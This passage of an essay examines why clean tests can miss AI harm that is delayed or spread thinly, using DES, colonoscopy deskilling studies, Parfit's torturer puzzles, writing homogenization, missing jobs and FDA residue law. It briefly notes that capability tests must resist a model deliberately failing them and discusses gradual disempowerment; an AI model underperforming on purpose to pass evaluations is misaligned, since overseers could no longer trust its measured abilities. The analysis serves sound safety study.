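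Arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities avoids part of this difficulty. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, it matters less whether tests can reveal that it would try. But the argument needs tests of ability that a model can't deliberately fail, and it becomes weaker as models improve. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

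## Harm that appears late

When developers calculate bounds from clean tests, they assume that harm shows by the time someone checks, but some harm takes longer. Its *latency* is the time between an exposure and when a given detector could first find the resulting harm. A reader can discover that a chatbot invented a quotation in a minute by looking it up, but if relying on the chatbot gradually weakened a student's ability to write, years might pass before anyone could tell.

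### No verdict without a date

Suppose an AI tutor harms some of its pupils, but no test can find the harm until five years after they start using it. An audit in the fourth year will find nothing, and the same audit in the sixth year will find harm. If a rule requires "no detectable harm" without giving a date, it is therefore unclear whether the tutor passes. If the rule means that nobody has found harm so far, the tutor passes for five years and then fails. If it means that nobody will ever find harm, the tutor fails from the start, though no test could have shown that at release.

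The evidential reading copes better, because a delay simply makes the detector less sensitive. Let F(t) be the share of harm that shows within a time t of the exposure. If a detector catches a share s of the harm that has shown, its overall sensitivity is s × F(t), and the upper bound on the rate of harm after n clean cases becomes

3 / (s × F(t) × n)

Suppose a developer follows 10,000 pupils for a year with a detector that catches all visible harm, and finds none. If all harm shows within a year, the upper bound on the share of pupils harmed is 0.03 per cent. If only a tenth of it does, the bound rises to 0.3 per cent. If none of it does, the study provides no upper bound, even if it follows ten million pupils for that year.

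### Harm already done

While harm stays hidden, more people are exposed. If N people a year start using a product and each has a probability p of being harmed, about N × p people are harmed every year. With a latency of L years, none of this shows for the first L years. By the time the first case appears, the number of people already harmed is

N × p × L

If an AI system gains 100 million new users a year, harms one in 10,000 of them, and the harm takes five years to appear, 50,000 people will have been harmed by the time the first cases appear (100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 5).

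Withdrawing the product that day would protect future users, but the 50,000 would still fall ill over the next five years unless someone found a treatment. If doctors took two more years to link the first cases to the product, the number would rise to 70,000. Some of them might be too late to make a legal claim.

The formula assumes that every case takes equally long to show. In practice, some cases appear early and can serve as a warning. If one in 1,000 of the harmed users fell ill within a year, the first year's users would include ten early cases, but someone would have to notice what those ten people had in common.

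When the number of users is growing, the visible cases understate the harm even more. Suppose the harm takes five years to appear and the number of new users doubles every year. After six years, only the first year's users have all reached that point, and 62 times as many people have joined since. For every case that doctors have seen, about 62 more will appear later.

### The daughters of women who took DES

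In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of their daughters. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* describes how Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston came across eight women aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Doctors knew of this very rare cancer in older women, but Herbst recalled that "none of us had heard of it in young people". According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES during pregnancy, and the doctors then began asking the others about it.

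Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then carried out a *case-control study*, which starts with people who have a disease and looks back for what distinguishes them from people who don't. They matched each of the eight patients with four women born within five days of her, in the same hospital and on the same type of ward, and interviewed the mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

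If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one exposed mother in each of those seven groups of five could equally well have been any of the five. The chance that she would be the patient's mother all seven times is

(1/5)^7 = 1/78,125

The study appeared in April 1971, roughly two decades after many of the exposures.

A trial that followed exposed daughters could easily have missed the link. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) gives the risk of this cancer as one in 1,000 from birth to age 34. A trial that followed 1,000 exposed daughters for all 34 years would have had a 37 per cent chance of finding no cases. A shorter trial would have done worse, because, according to *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987), doctors most often diagnosed the cancer between the ages of 14 and 22. Herbst and his colleagues needed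 only eight patients because the disease was almost unheard of at that age, whereas eight extra cases of a common illness would probably have gone unnoticed.

Reassuring evidence also took a long time to gather. After the 1971 study, people feared that a large share of the exposed daughters would develop the cancer. As the daughters grew up, researchers were able to establish that the share was much lower.

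### Endoscopists who worked with AI

One possible delayed harm from AI is that doctors who use it become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

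Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, and then switched it on or left it off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

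A hospital that used AI for every patient could not have seen this drop, because it would have had no unassisted examinations to count. With the tool on, the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was not significantly different from their rate before the tool arrived. Someone who compared only the examinations done after it arrived would have concluded that AI helped, since the rate was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

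There are reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the tool on, the detection rate was somewhat lower than before. The endoscopists may have lost more skill than the tool made up for, or the patients may have been different. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but other differences may remain. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the drop harmed patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and called this study an early signal.

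A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

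Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any deskilling might be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, though improvement with practice over such a long period may have masked a loss.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a sizeable loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. At the lower end, they would find polyps at a rate of about 23 per cent instead of 28.3, a fall almost as large as the one in Poland.

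### Slow and cumulative harm

Each pregnancy exposed to DES carried its own risk, and doctors could eventually count the cases. Some researchers worry that AI could cause harm that doesn't come in separate cases. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call one version *gradual disempowerment*. They observe that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, create and govern. They argue that as AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests and people have less power to make them do so. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in the others. Eventually, humanity could lose control for good without any AI system seizing power.

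Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event causes an irreversible collapse. In one scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices have left people distrustful and institutions fragile. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too weak and divided to respond together.

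The formula for hidden harm doesn't fit this scenario, because before the blackout there may have been little harm, only growing fragility. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this with banks that gradually held less cash in reserve. For years, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing prompted stricter rules. A regulator who looked only for bank failures would have seen a healthy system until shortly before the crisis. Central banks now use *stress tests*, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes monitoring whether disruptions from AI are approaching critical thresholds. But there is no agreed measure of how much strain a society can take, and Vredenburgh thinks such measures still need work.

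Judging releases one at a time creates another problem, which Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A precautionary rule may apply to a long series of decisions taken together but to none of them individually. Suppose a regulator blocks any release with more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A hundred releases, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance, would all pass, although together they carry about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

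Critics of gradual disempowerment doubt that people would let it happen. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, possibly with help from capable AI, and that people would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages. Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a small group of people. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AI does what its developers intend.

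In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also criticizes both theories for including feedback that makes matters worse but omitting feedback that might slow things down, such as protest, political conflict and refusal to adopt a technology. On this view, fear of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of Davidson's notes, defenders of the theory reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that people noticed British kings losing their power, since Charles I was beheaded in the process.

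This exchange suggests that responding to the harm may be harder than detecting it. Economists would notice if wages fell to a small share of national income, but people might no longer be able to do anything about it. One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, imagines rival states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. Better diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author isn't certain which, and neither side of the debate has evidence that would settle it. But Davidson's optimism depends on people being able to act once they see the trouble, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that ability.

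### The cost of waiting

One objection to worrying about delayed harm is that people can also die while a useful product waits for approval. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which endoscopists of all skill levels found adenomas more often with AI. If those hospitals had waited several years to rule out deskilling, their doctors would have missed some of these adenomas. But the benefit, like the harm, is partly uncertain because it takes years to measure. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies have yet to show whether finding more small polyps reduces cancer deaths.

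The product that harms one user in 10,000 after five years might also save the life of one user in 5,000. In that case, withholding it from 100 million new users a year for five years would prevent 50,000 harms but allow 100,000 deaths. Even if every harm were a death, waiting would be worse than releasing the product.

*Staged release* is a compromise in which the developer gives the product to a small group, watches for harm, and expands the release if it finds none. If the product harms one user in 10,000, a first group of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person it harms. If the harm shows within a month, everyone else loses only a month's benefit, and the delay is usually worthwhile.

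Staged release involves a much worse trade-off when harm takes five years to appear. Either everyone else waits five years, or the developer expands before the harm can appear in the first group. A company that doubled its users every six months would have 1,024 times as many by then. Expanding in stages would limit early exposure, but it would provide no evidence about the delayed harm.

An early marker can shorten the wait for evidence of harm. Researchers who study colonoscopy can count adenomas within months instead of waiting for cancers, because doctors who detect adenomas at higher rates prevent more cancer. Schools that use an AI tutor could test every term how well pupils work without it. But a marker is useful only if it tracks the harm, and nobody had one for the cancers DES caused.

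Staged release also assumes that a developer can stop. The value of that ability can be estimated roughly. Let q be the probability that a release will cause a loss of H lives, d the chance that waiting T years would reveal this beforehand, and B the number of lives that the product would save each year. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × d × H > T × B

Suppose q is 1 per cent, d is one half and B is 1,000. If the release can't be undone and could kill a million people, waiting saves 5,000 lives on average, which justifies a wait of up to five years. If the developer could notice the harm and stop after 1,000 deaths, waiting would save only five lives on average, and a two-day wait would be too long.

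Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but only if people learn something in the meantime. If d is zero, a delay leads to deaths without preventing any harm, unless the product would do more harm than good on average, in which case the developer shouldn't release it at all.

Some releases are hard to undo from the start. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Others become irreversible gradually, as firms dismiss the staff who used to do the work and schools stop teaching the skill. Staged release is a poor answer to gradual disempowerment for this reason, and because a small trial can't show what happens when most of an economy depends on AI. Waiting might not reveal it either. Preserving the ability to go back may be more useful, for example by having doctors work without AI on some days and counting what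 they find. The Polish centres had such days, which may not have protected the endoscopists' skills but did reveal the drop within three months.

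## Harm spread thinly over many people

Harm that appears immediately can still escape notice if it is *diffuse*, or spread over so many people that no single case stands out. On the threshold reading, a developer may ignore such harm because anything below the detection limit is too small to matter. Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar idea that an act can't be wrong if nobody can feel its effects.

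### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known case, which Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current very slightly for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

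The torturers might defend themselves like this:

1. No torturer's act makes a difference that any victim can feel.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes a difference that she can feel.
3. So no torturer's act harms anyone.
4. If none of the acts harms anyone, the acts together harm no one.
5. So the torturers harm no one.

The victims are in agony, so something in the argument must be wrong. Parfit thought that pain could become less bad by an amount too small to notice, which contradicts step 2. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that such effects matter morally but finds his arguments "highly questionable". The philosopher Jonathan Glover held that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues by analogy that two halves of a pat of butter may feel equally heavy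 even though a good enough scale will show that one is heavier, and nobody would insist that they weigh the same because they feel the same.

Butter has a weight whether or not anyone feels it, but pain may have no size apart from how it feels. Kagan (2011) finds it very hard to believe that a pain could be worse without being perceptibly worse. Haybron's refrigerator owner, who noticed the noise only when it stopped, shows that people can overlook an unpleasant experience. The noise had a fairly large effect, though, so the example doesn't prove that some effects are too small for anyone to feel.

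Parfit also rejected step 4. In another of his cases, two snipers shoot the same man through the heart at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither sniper makes a difference to whether he dies, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms no one. The set is hard to specify, though. Critics point out that Parfit's view requires a least harmful set of acts, yet he also holds that adding or removing one act makes no difference.

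Spiekermann tries to repair this by looking for the smallest groups of acts that a victim would notice. Suppose the victim always feels two extra presses but never one. Each press then belongs to pairs she would feel, and pressing is wrong as long as the other press in some such pair may or may not still happen. If the other 999 torturers have already pressed, one more press can't make a noticeable difference, so Spiekermann thinks it is permissible, though Parfit was inclined to disagree.

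### Must some step be noticeable?

Kagan rejects step 1. He denies that many acts together could make a morally relevant difference without any single act making a perceptible one.

His example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens raised for slaughter. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken raised.

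Kagan argues that the torture must have a similar structure. If someone asked a victim "Are you in pain?" after each press, she would say no at the start and yes at the end. Her answer would have to change at some press, so Kagan infers that at least one state must feel different from the one before it.

Nefsky and Spiekermann think this inference is a mistake. The victim could truthfully say both that the current step feels just like the last one and that it now hurts. Similarly, a row of patches can change from green to orange so gradually that no two neighbours look different. Gunnemyr objects that even if each victim has thresholds, crossing one may not be perceptible. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further, suggesting that in some cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

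The dispute affects how we should blame a single torturer, but no side supports the threshold reading. If Kagan is right, each press has some chance of making the pain noticeably worse, and a responsible person would weigh that risk. Even if he is wrong, the presses together still cause agony.

The threshold reading has some appeal because some small effects are harmless. If each torturer gave one imperceptible shock to a different person, nobody would be in pain. In Parfit's case, the shocks are just as weak, but they all reach the same victims, so together they cause pain. Measuring one shock can't distinguish between the two cases.

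### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who is both torturer and victim. She wears a device with a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000 that passes a current through her body. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each turn seems to earn her money without adding pain. At 1,000 she is in such pain that, as White (2017) describes the case, she would return all $10 million to turn the device off.

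A simple calculation suggests where she goes wrong. It assumes that pain can be expressed in money. If the pain at 1,000 outweighs $10 million, then the average turn adds more than $10,000 worth of pain. At least some turns therefore add pain that outweighs the payment, although none of them seems to.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that some adjacent settings must feel different, because otherwise she would still be comfortable at 1,000. They suggest that the difference may be in the probability of feeling a given level of pain. In their example, she has an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort at setting 10 and a 19 per cent chance at setting 11. They compare this with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If someone keeps raising the voltage in tiny steps, one of them will change the reading from 0 to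 1.

A developer who compares each update only with the version before it can end up in the self-torturer's position. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of test prompts, and each of 20 updates adds 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts per version, each update has about a 95 per cent chance of showing no significant increase over the last one. After 20 updates the rate is 6 per cent. A comparison with the original version would easily reveal the change, since about 60 prompts in 1,000 would produce harmful answers instead of 20. The self-torturer could also protect herself by comparing each setting with 0.

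### Ten thousand people a year

The same problem arises with risks. Suppose an AI system with a billion users raises each user's yearly risk of a serious illness from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent. The extra risk to each user is one in 100,000, so about 10,000 more people become ill every year. Each of them has the full illness, so the harm is spread thinly only in the sense that nobody knows in advance whom it will affect.

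To detect the increase, researchers could run a trial in which half the participants use the system and half don't. The rule of three doesn't apply, because there would be plenty of illness in both groups. They would have to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, and the number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

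The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to *power* of 80 per cent, which is the chance of finding the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.01001, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.00990 + 0.00991) / 0.00001² ≈ 1,550,000,000

The two groups together would need 3.1 billion people, about three times as many as use the system. Even if researchers could make a randomly chosen half of the billion users stop, they would detect the increase only a little more than a third of the time.

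The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent would take only about 163,000 people in each group. A trial with 100,000 people in each group, far larger than most, could reliably detect a rise to about 1.13 per cent. Among a billion users, that rise would mean 1.3 million extra illnesses a year. On the threshold reading, any smaller increase would count as no harm.

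As with DES, extra cases are easier to notice when the illness is rare. If this illness normally affected one person in a million each year, a billion people would have about 1,000 cases, and an extra 10,000 would be hard to miss. Under the threshold reading, these 10,000 people would therefore count if their illness was rare but not if it was common, although they would be just as ill.

A developer could reasonably reply that people routinely accept risks of one in 100,000, and that the system's benefits may justify this one. That argument supports weighing the 10,000 illnesses against the benefits, but the threshold reading counts the illnesses as zero.

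### Unseen, untraced or visible only in totals

Diffuse harm can escape a detector in three ways, which need different remedies.

A trial with 100,000 people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect the rise in illness from 1 to 1.001 per cent. A larger trial would help, and so might a different kind of evidence. If the system caused illness by telling people to take the wrong dose of a drug, for example, auditors could search its conversations for wrong doses instead of counting illnesses.

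Sometimes people can see the effect but can't trace it to a cause. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons connected with her sex or race. She knows she was rejected, but if the system gives no reasons, she may have no way to show that it treated her unfairly. Deepak P. worries that rules aimed at visible harm would let such a system pass as safe, and that developers could even benefit from keeping it opaque. An explanation of each decision might solve her problem, but a larger number of applicants would not.

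Sometimes the effect appears only in totals. At a risk of 1 per cent, about ten million of the billion users fall ill each year, and chance typically moves that number by about 3,000. If health authorities knew exactly how many illnesses to expect, an extra 10,000 would be detectable, though nobody could say which patients would otherwise have stayed well. In practice, an ageing population or a change in how doctors record the illness could easily shift the total by more than that, so the authorities might see the rise and still not know what caused it.

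### More uniform writing

Suppose a chatbot suggests the same opening to a thousand students. Each essay may be better for it, and a teacher who reads only one will find nothing wrong. A classifier that checks conversations one at a time would also miss the problem, however sensitive it was, because detecting the similarity requires comparing essays. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) calls this *homogenization* and defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs.

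There is fair evidence that language models make people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced a less diverse set of essays. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. In a third study, by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a model to generate ideas produced more similar ideas as a group, though each felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), cited in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), found that AI suggestions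 pushed writing towards Western styles.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. The second effect is potentially more serious, since influencing a billion people slightly in the same direction could change public opinion without any of them noticing the influence.

Other researchers are more cautious. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* says that the controlled studies only partly support the claim that AI makes writing more homogeneous. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which reveals little about people who use AI for help. The co-writing experiments avoid that problem, but they can't show how much writing has changed outside the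 laboratory.

The detection methods may also be flawed. Researchers often measure how similar texts are by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the directions in which the embeddings point. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* argues that this measure responds to length first. If so, it could change when AI makes people's essays longer or shorter, even if their ideas stay as varied as before. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence that language models themselves give uniform answers to open-ended questions.

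It is also unclear how much harm uniformity does. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced better stories with AI, and any loss fell on readers, who had less variety to choose from. A single assistant may pull everyone towards the same ideas, so *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compares writers with no AI, one general assistant or two specialised ones. If several assistants preserved variety, AI might improve stories without leaving readers less choice.

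### Jobs that nobody offered

A graduate may know if she loses a job to AI, but when AI leads an employer not to advertise a job she could have had, she has no rejection to complain about.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the gap to slower hiring, describing the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

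The total is easy to see, but nobody can say how much of it AI caused. The report mentions other possible causes, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. An earlier summary, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), lists overhiring and streamlining along with automation. The timing also suggests that AI can't be the whole explanation. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. But those sectors have kept increasing their output with fewer workers, as one would expect if machines were doing more of the work.

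The estimate also depends heavily on its baseline. If the baseline for white-collar employment were 1 per cent below the old trend, the gap would shrink by about 330,000 jobs, or more than a fifth.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment. They expected summer 2026 to be a good time to find it, because AI use at work had become widespread and many graduates look for jobs in summer. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some evidence linking unemployment to whether an occupation allowed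 remote work.

These results count against a large, sudden rise in graduate unemployment, but they don't rule out the missing jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café still counts as employed. Job advertisements may be a better measure of that kind of loss. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. That comparison makes AI a more plausible cause, though industries that adopted AI early may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic.

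## A law that defined safety by detection

Since 1962, American law has let farmers feed animals drugs that cause cancer, as long as approved tests find none of the drug in the meat. This rule is the closest precedent for a standard of undetectable harm. Regulators, companies and courts have argued for decades about which test counts and what should happen when chemists invent a better one.

### An exception to a ban

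The ban dates from 1958, when Congress began to require proof that a food additive was safe before anyone could sell it. Under the *Delaney Clause* of that law, no additive counts as safe at any dose if "it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Courts held in 1987 and 1992 that regulators could not make an exception even for a trivial risk. In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues to a different standard, "reasonable certainty of no harm".

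Cattle farmers used DES, the synthetic oestrogen that doctors also gave to pregnant women, because it made the animals gain weight on less feed. DES causes cancer, but it leaves an animal's body quickly. Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told Congress in 1960 that the clause was "needlessly stringent" for livestock drugs that left no residue in meat, milk or eggs. Two years later Congress added an exception, the *DES proviso*. It allows a carcinogen in animal feed if the drug doesn't harm the animals and "no residue of the additive will be found" in the food by methods regulators have approved.

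Congress wrote "found" rather than "present", so a drug can meet this condition even when the meat contains traces of it too small for the approved method to detect. The Department of Justice points this out in a 1995 legal opinion, *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*.

Representative Leonor Sullivan objected to this at the time, reminding colleagues that the government had spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market after someone found residues of a supposedly safe drug in their skin. New tests often revealed residues that earlier ones had missed, she said, "but by then the damage is done". Her amendment to remove the proviso failed. Manufacturers, by contrast, feared that officials would keep looking for more sensitive tests and use them to cancel old approvals. Flemming assured them that his department would not change a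 method until new science clearly showed the need.

The proviso doesn't go as far as the constitutive reading, because a clean test doesn't make a drug legally safe. A clean test lifts the automatic ban, but the maker must still show that the drug is safe.

### Residues that did not count

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a test for DES that used the uteruses of mice. According to the court opinion in *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, this test never found DES in the meat of cattle that had received the permitted dose and been taken off the drug 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture began using gas-liquid chromatography, which was quicker and apparently more sensitive, and found small amounts of DES in beef livers.

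The FDA withdrew its approval of DES in feed in August 1972. It let farmers keep using pellets implanted in the animal's ear, which released about a thirtieth as much of the drug, while government scientists ran a third kind of test. They used implants containing radioactive DES, which one of the manufacturers had made for the test, and could still trace residues 120 days later. The FDA received the results on 16 April 1973 and withdrew its approval of the implants 11 days later, without a hearing.

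A federal appeals court overturned that decision in January 1974, mainly because the FDA had not shown the manufacturers the new evidence and let them answer it. The court also held that the FDA could not use the radioactive tracer results to trigger the Delaney Clause's ban, because the only test in its regulations was the mouse test, which still found nothing.

The FDA could still try to show that DES was unsafe under the law's general provisions, but it would need some evidence that these residues, in these amounts, might be dangerous. Its own commissioner had said there was no reason to think the implants were a public health hazard. The manufacturers also argued that the residues came from impurities in the radioactive implants used for the test, which would make them an artifact of the test. The court thought the manufacturers deserved a hearing on that argument and let them sell the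 implants in the meantime.

There were reasons to disregard a residue that government scientists had measured, even though doing so seems perverse. A new test can be wrong, and a manufacturer could hardly rely on an approval that any laboratory could cancel. The tracer also worked only on animals given radioactive DES, so inspectors could not have used it on ordinary carcasses. The FDA could still approve a better method by regulation, after which its findings would count. The agency eventually held the hearing and withdrew approval of DES for livestock in 1979, and the same court upheld the withdrawal in 1980.

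### One in a million

As detection methods improved, the FDA found that it could never conclude that no trace of a substance remained in food, so in 1987 it gave "no residue" a technical meaning. It used animal studies to calculate the dietary concentration that corresponded to a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. Anything below that concentration counted as no residue, even if the approved test could detect it.

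If all 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from the drug, about 340 would get it, or roughly four a year. No study of patients could pick those cases out from all the other cancers. The FDA avoids this problem by looking for the chemical instead of the disease, and calculating in advance how much of it would matter.

In 1995 the Department of Justice answered three questions about this system. On the first, it said the FDA may refuse to approve a test because it isn't sensitive enough to detect the residue at the one-in-a-million level. The food law requires makers to demonstrate safety, and it would be odd if a weak test let them avoid doing so. If no test is good enough, the exception doesn't apply and the drug is banned.

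The agencies also asked whether the FDA must switch to a more sensitive test whenever one becomes available. The department said no, partly because of Flemming's promise to the manufacturers. The FDA had once generally expected the best available method. The department thought this policy might be permissible, but nothing in the law required it.

The answer to the last question was again no, so the FDA may not disregard a residue that the approved test has found, even if it poses no significant risk. The plain meaning of "no residue" rules out any residue that has been detected. The technical definition from 1987 was therefore unlawful.

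Together, these answers mean that whether the FDA must ban a drug can depend on the sensitivity of the approved test, even when the meat is the same. The department acknowledged this odd consequence in a footnote. Suppose that one part per billion of a drug corresponds to the one-in-a-million risk, and that the meat contains half a part per billion. If the test can detect a tenth of a part per billion, the FDA must ban the drug. If the test can detect only one part per billion or more, the FDA may allow the drug. The FDA doesn't have to look for a trivial residue, but it can't ignore one that it finds.

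The FDA changed its definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), after receiving no comments. A method must now detect the residue at the one-in-a-million level or below, and it must find none. *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), as amended in the Code of Federal Regulations, still contained this rule in August 2026. Manufacturers have a reason not to exceed the required sensitivity, because a more sensitive test can only make their drug harder to approve. The FDA noted that farmers might have to wait longer between the last dose and slaughter.

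Other rules in food law also depend on detection, and some have not lasted. In October 2025, an appeals court struck down an exemption from bioengineered food labelling for highly refined foods in which modified genetic material was undetectable (Guggenheim, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods*). That rule concerned what shoppers should be told, so nobody had to decide whether the foods were dangerous.

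### Carbadox

Farmers add the drug carbadox to pig feed to treat dysentery and other infections. The FDA first approved it in 1972, although it causes cancer in laboratory animals. Its maker, Phibro Animal Health, says farmers give it to more than 35 million pigs a year.

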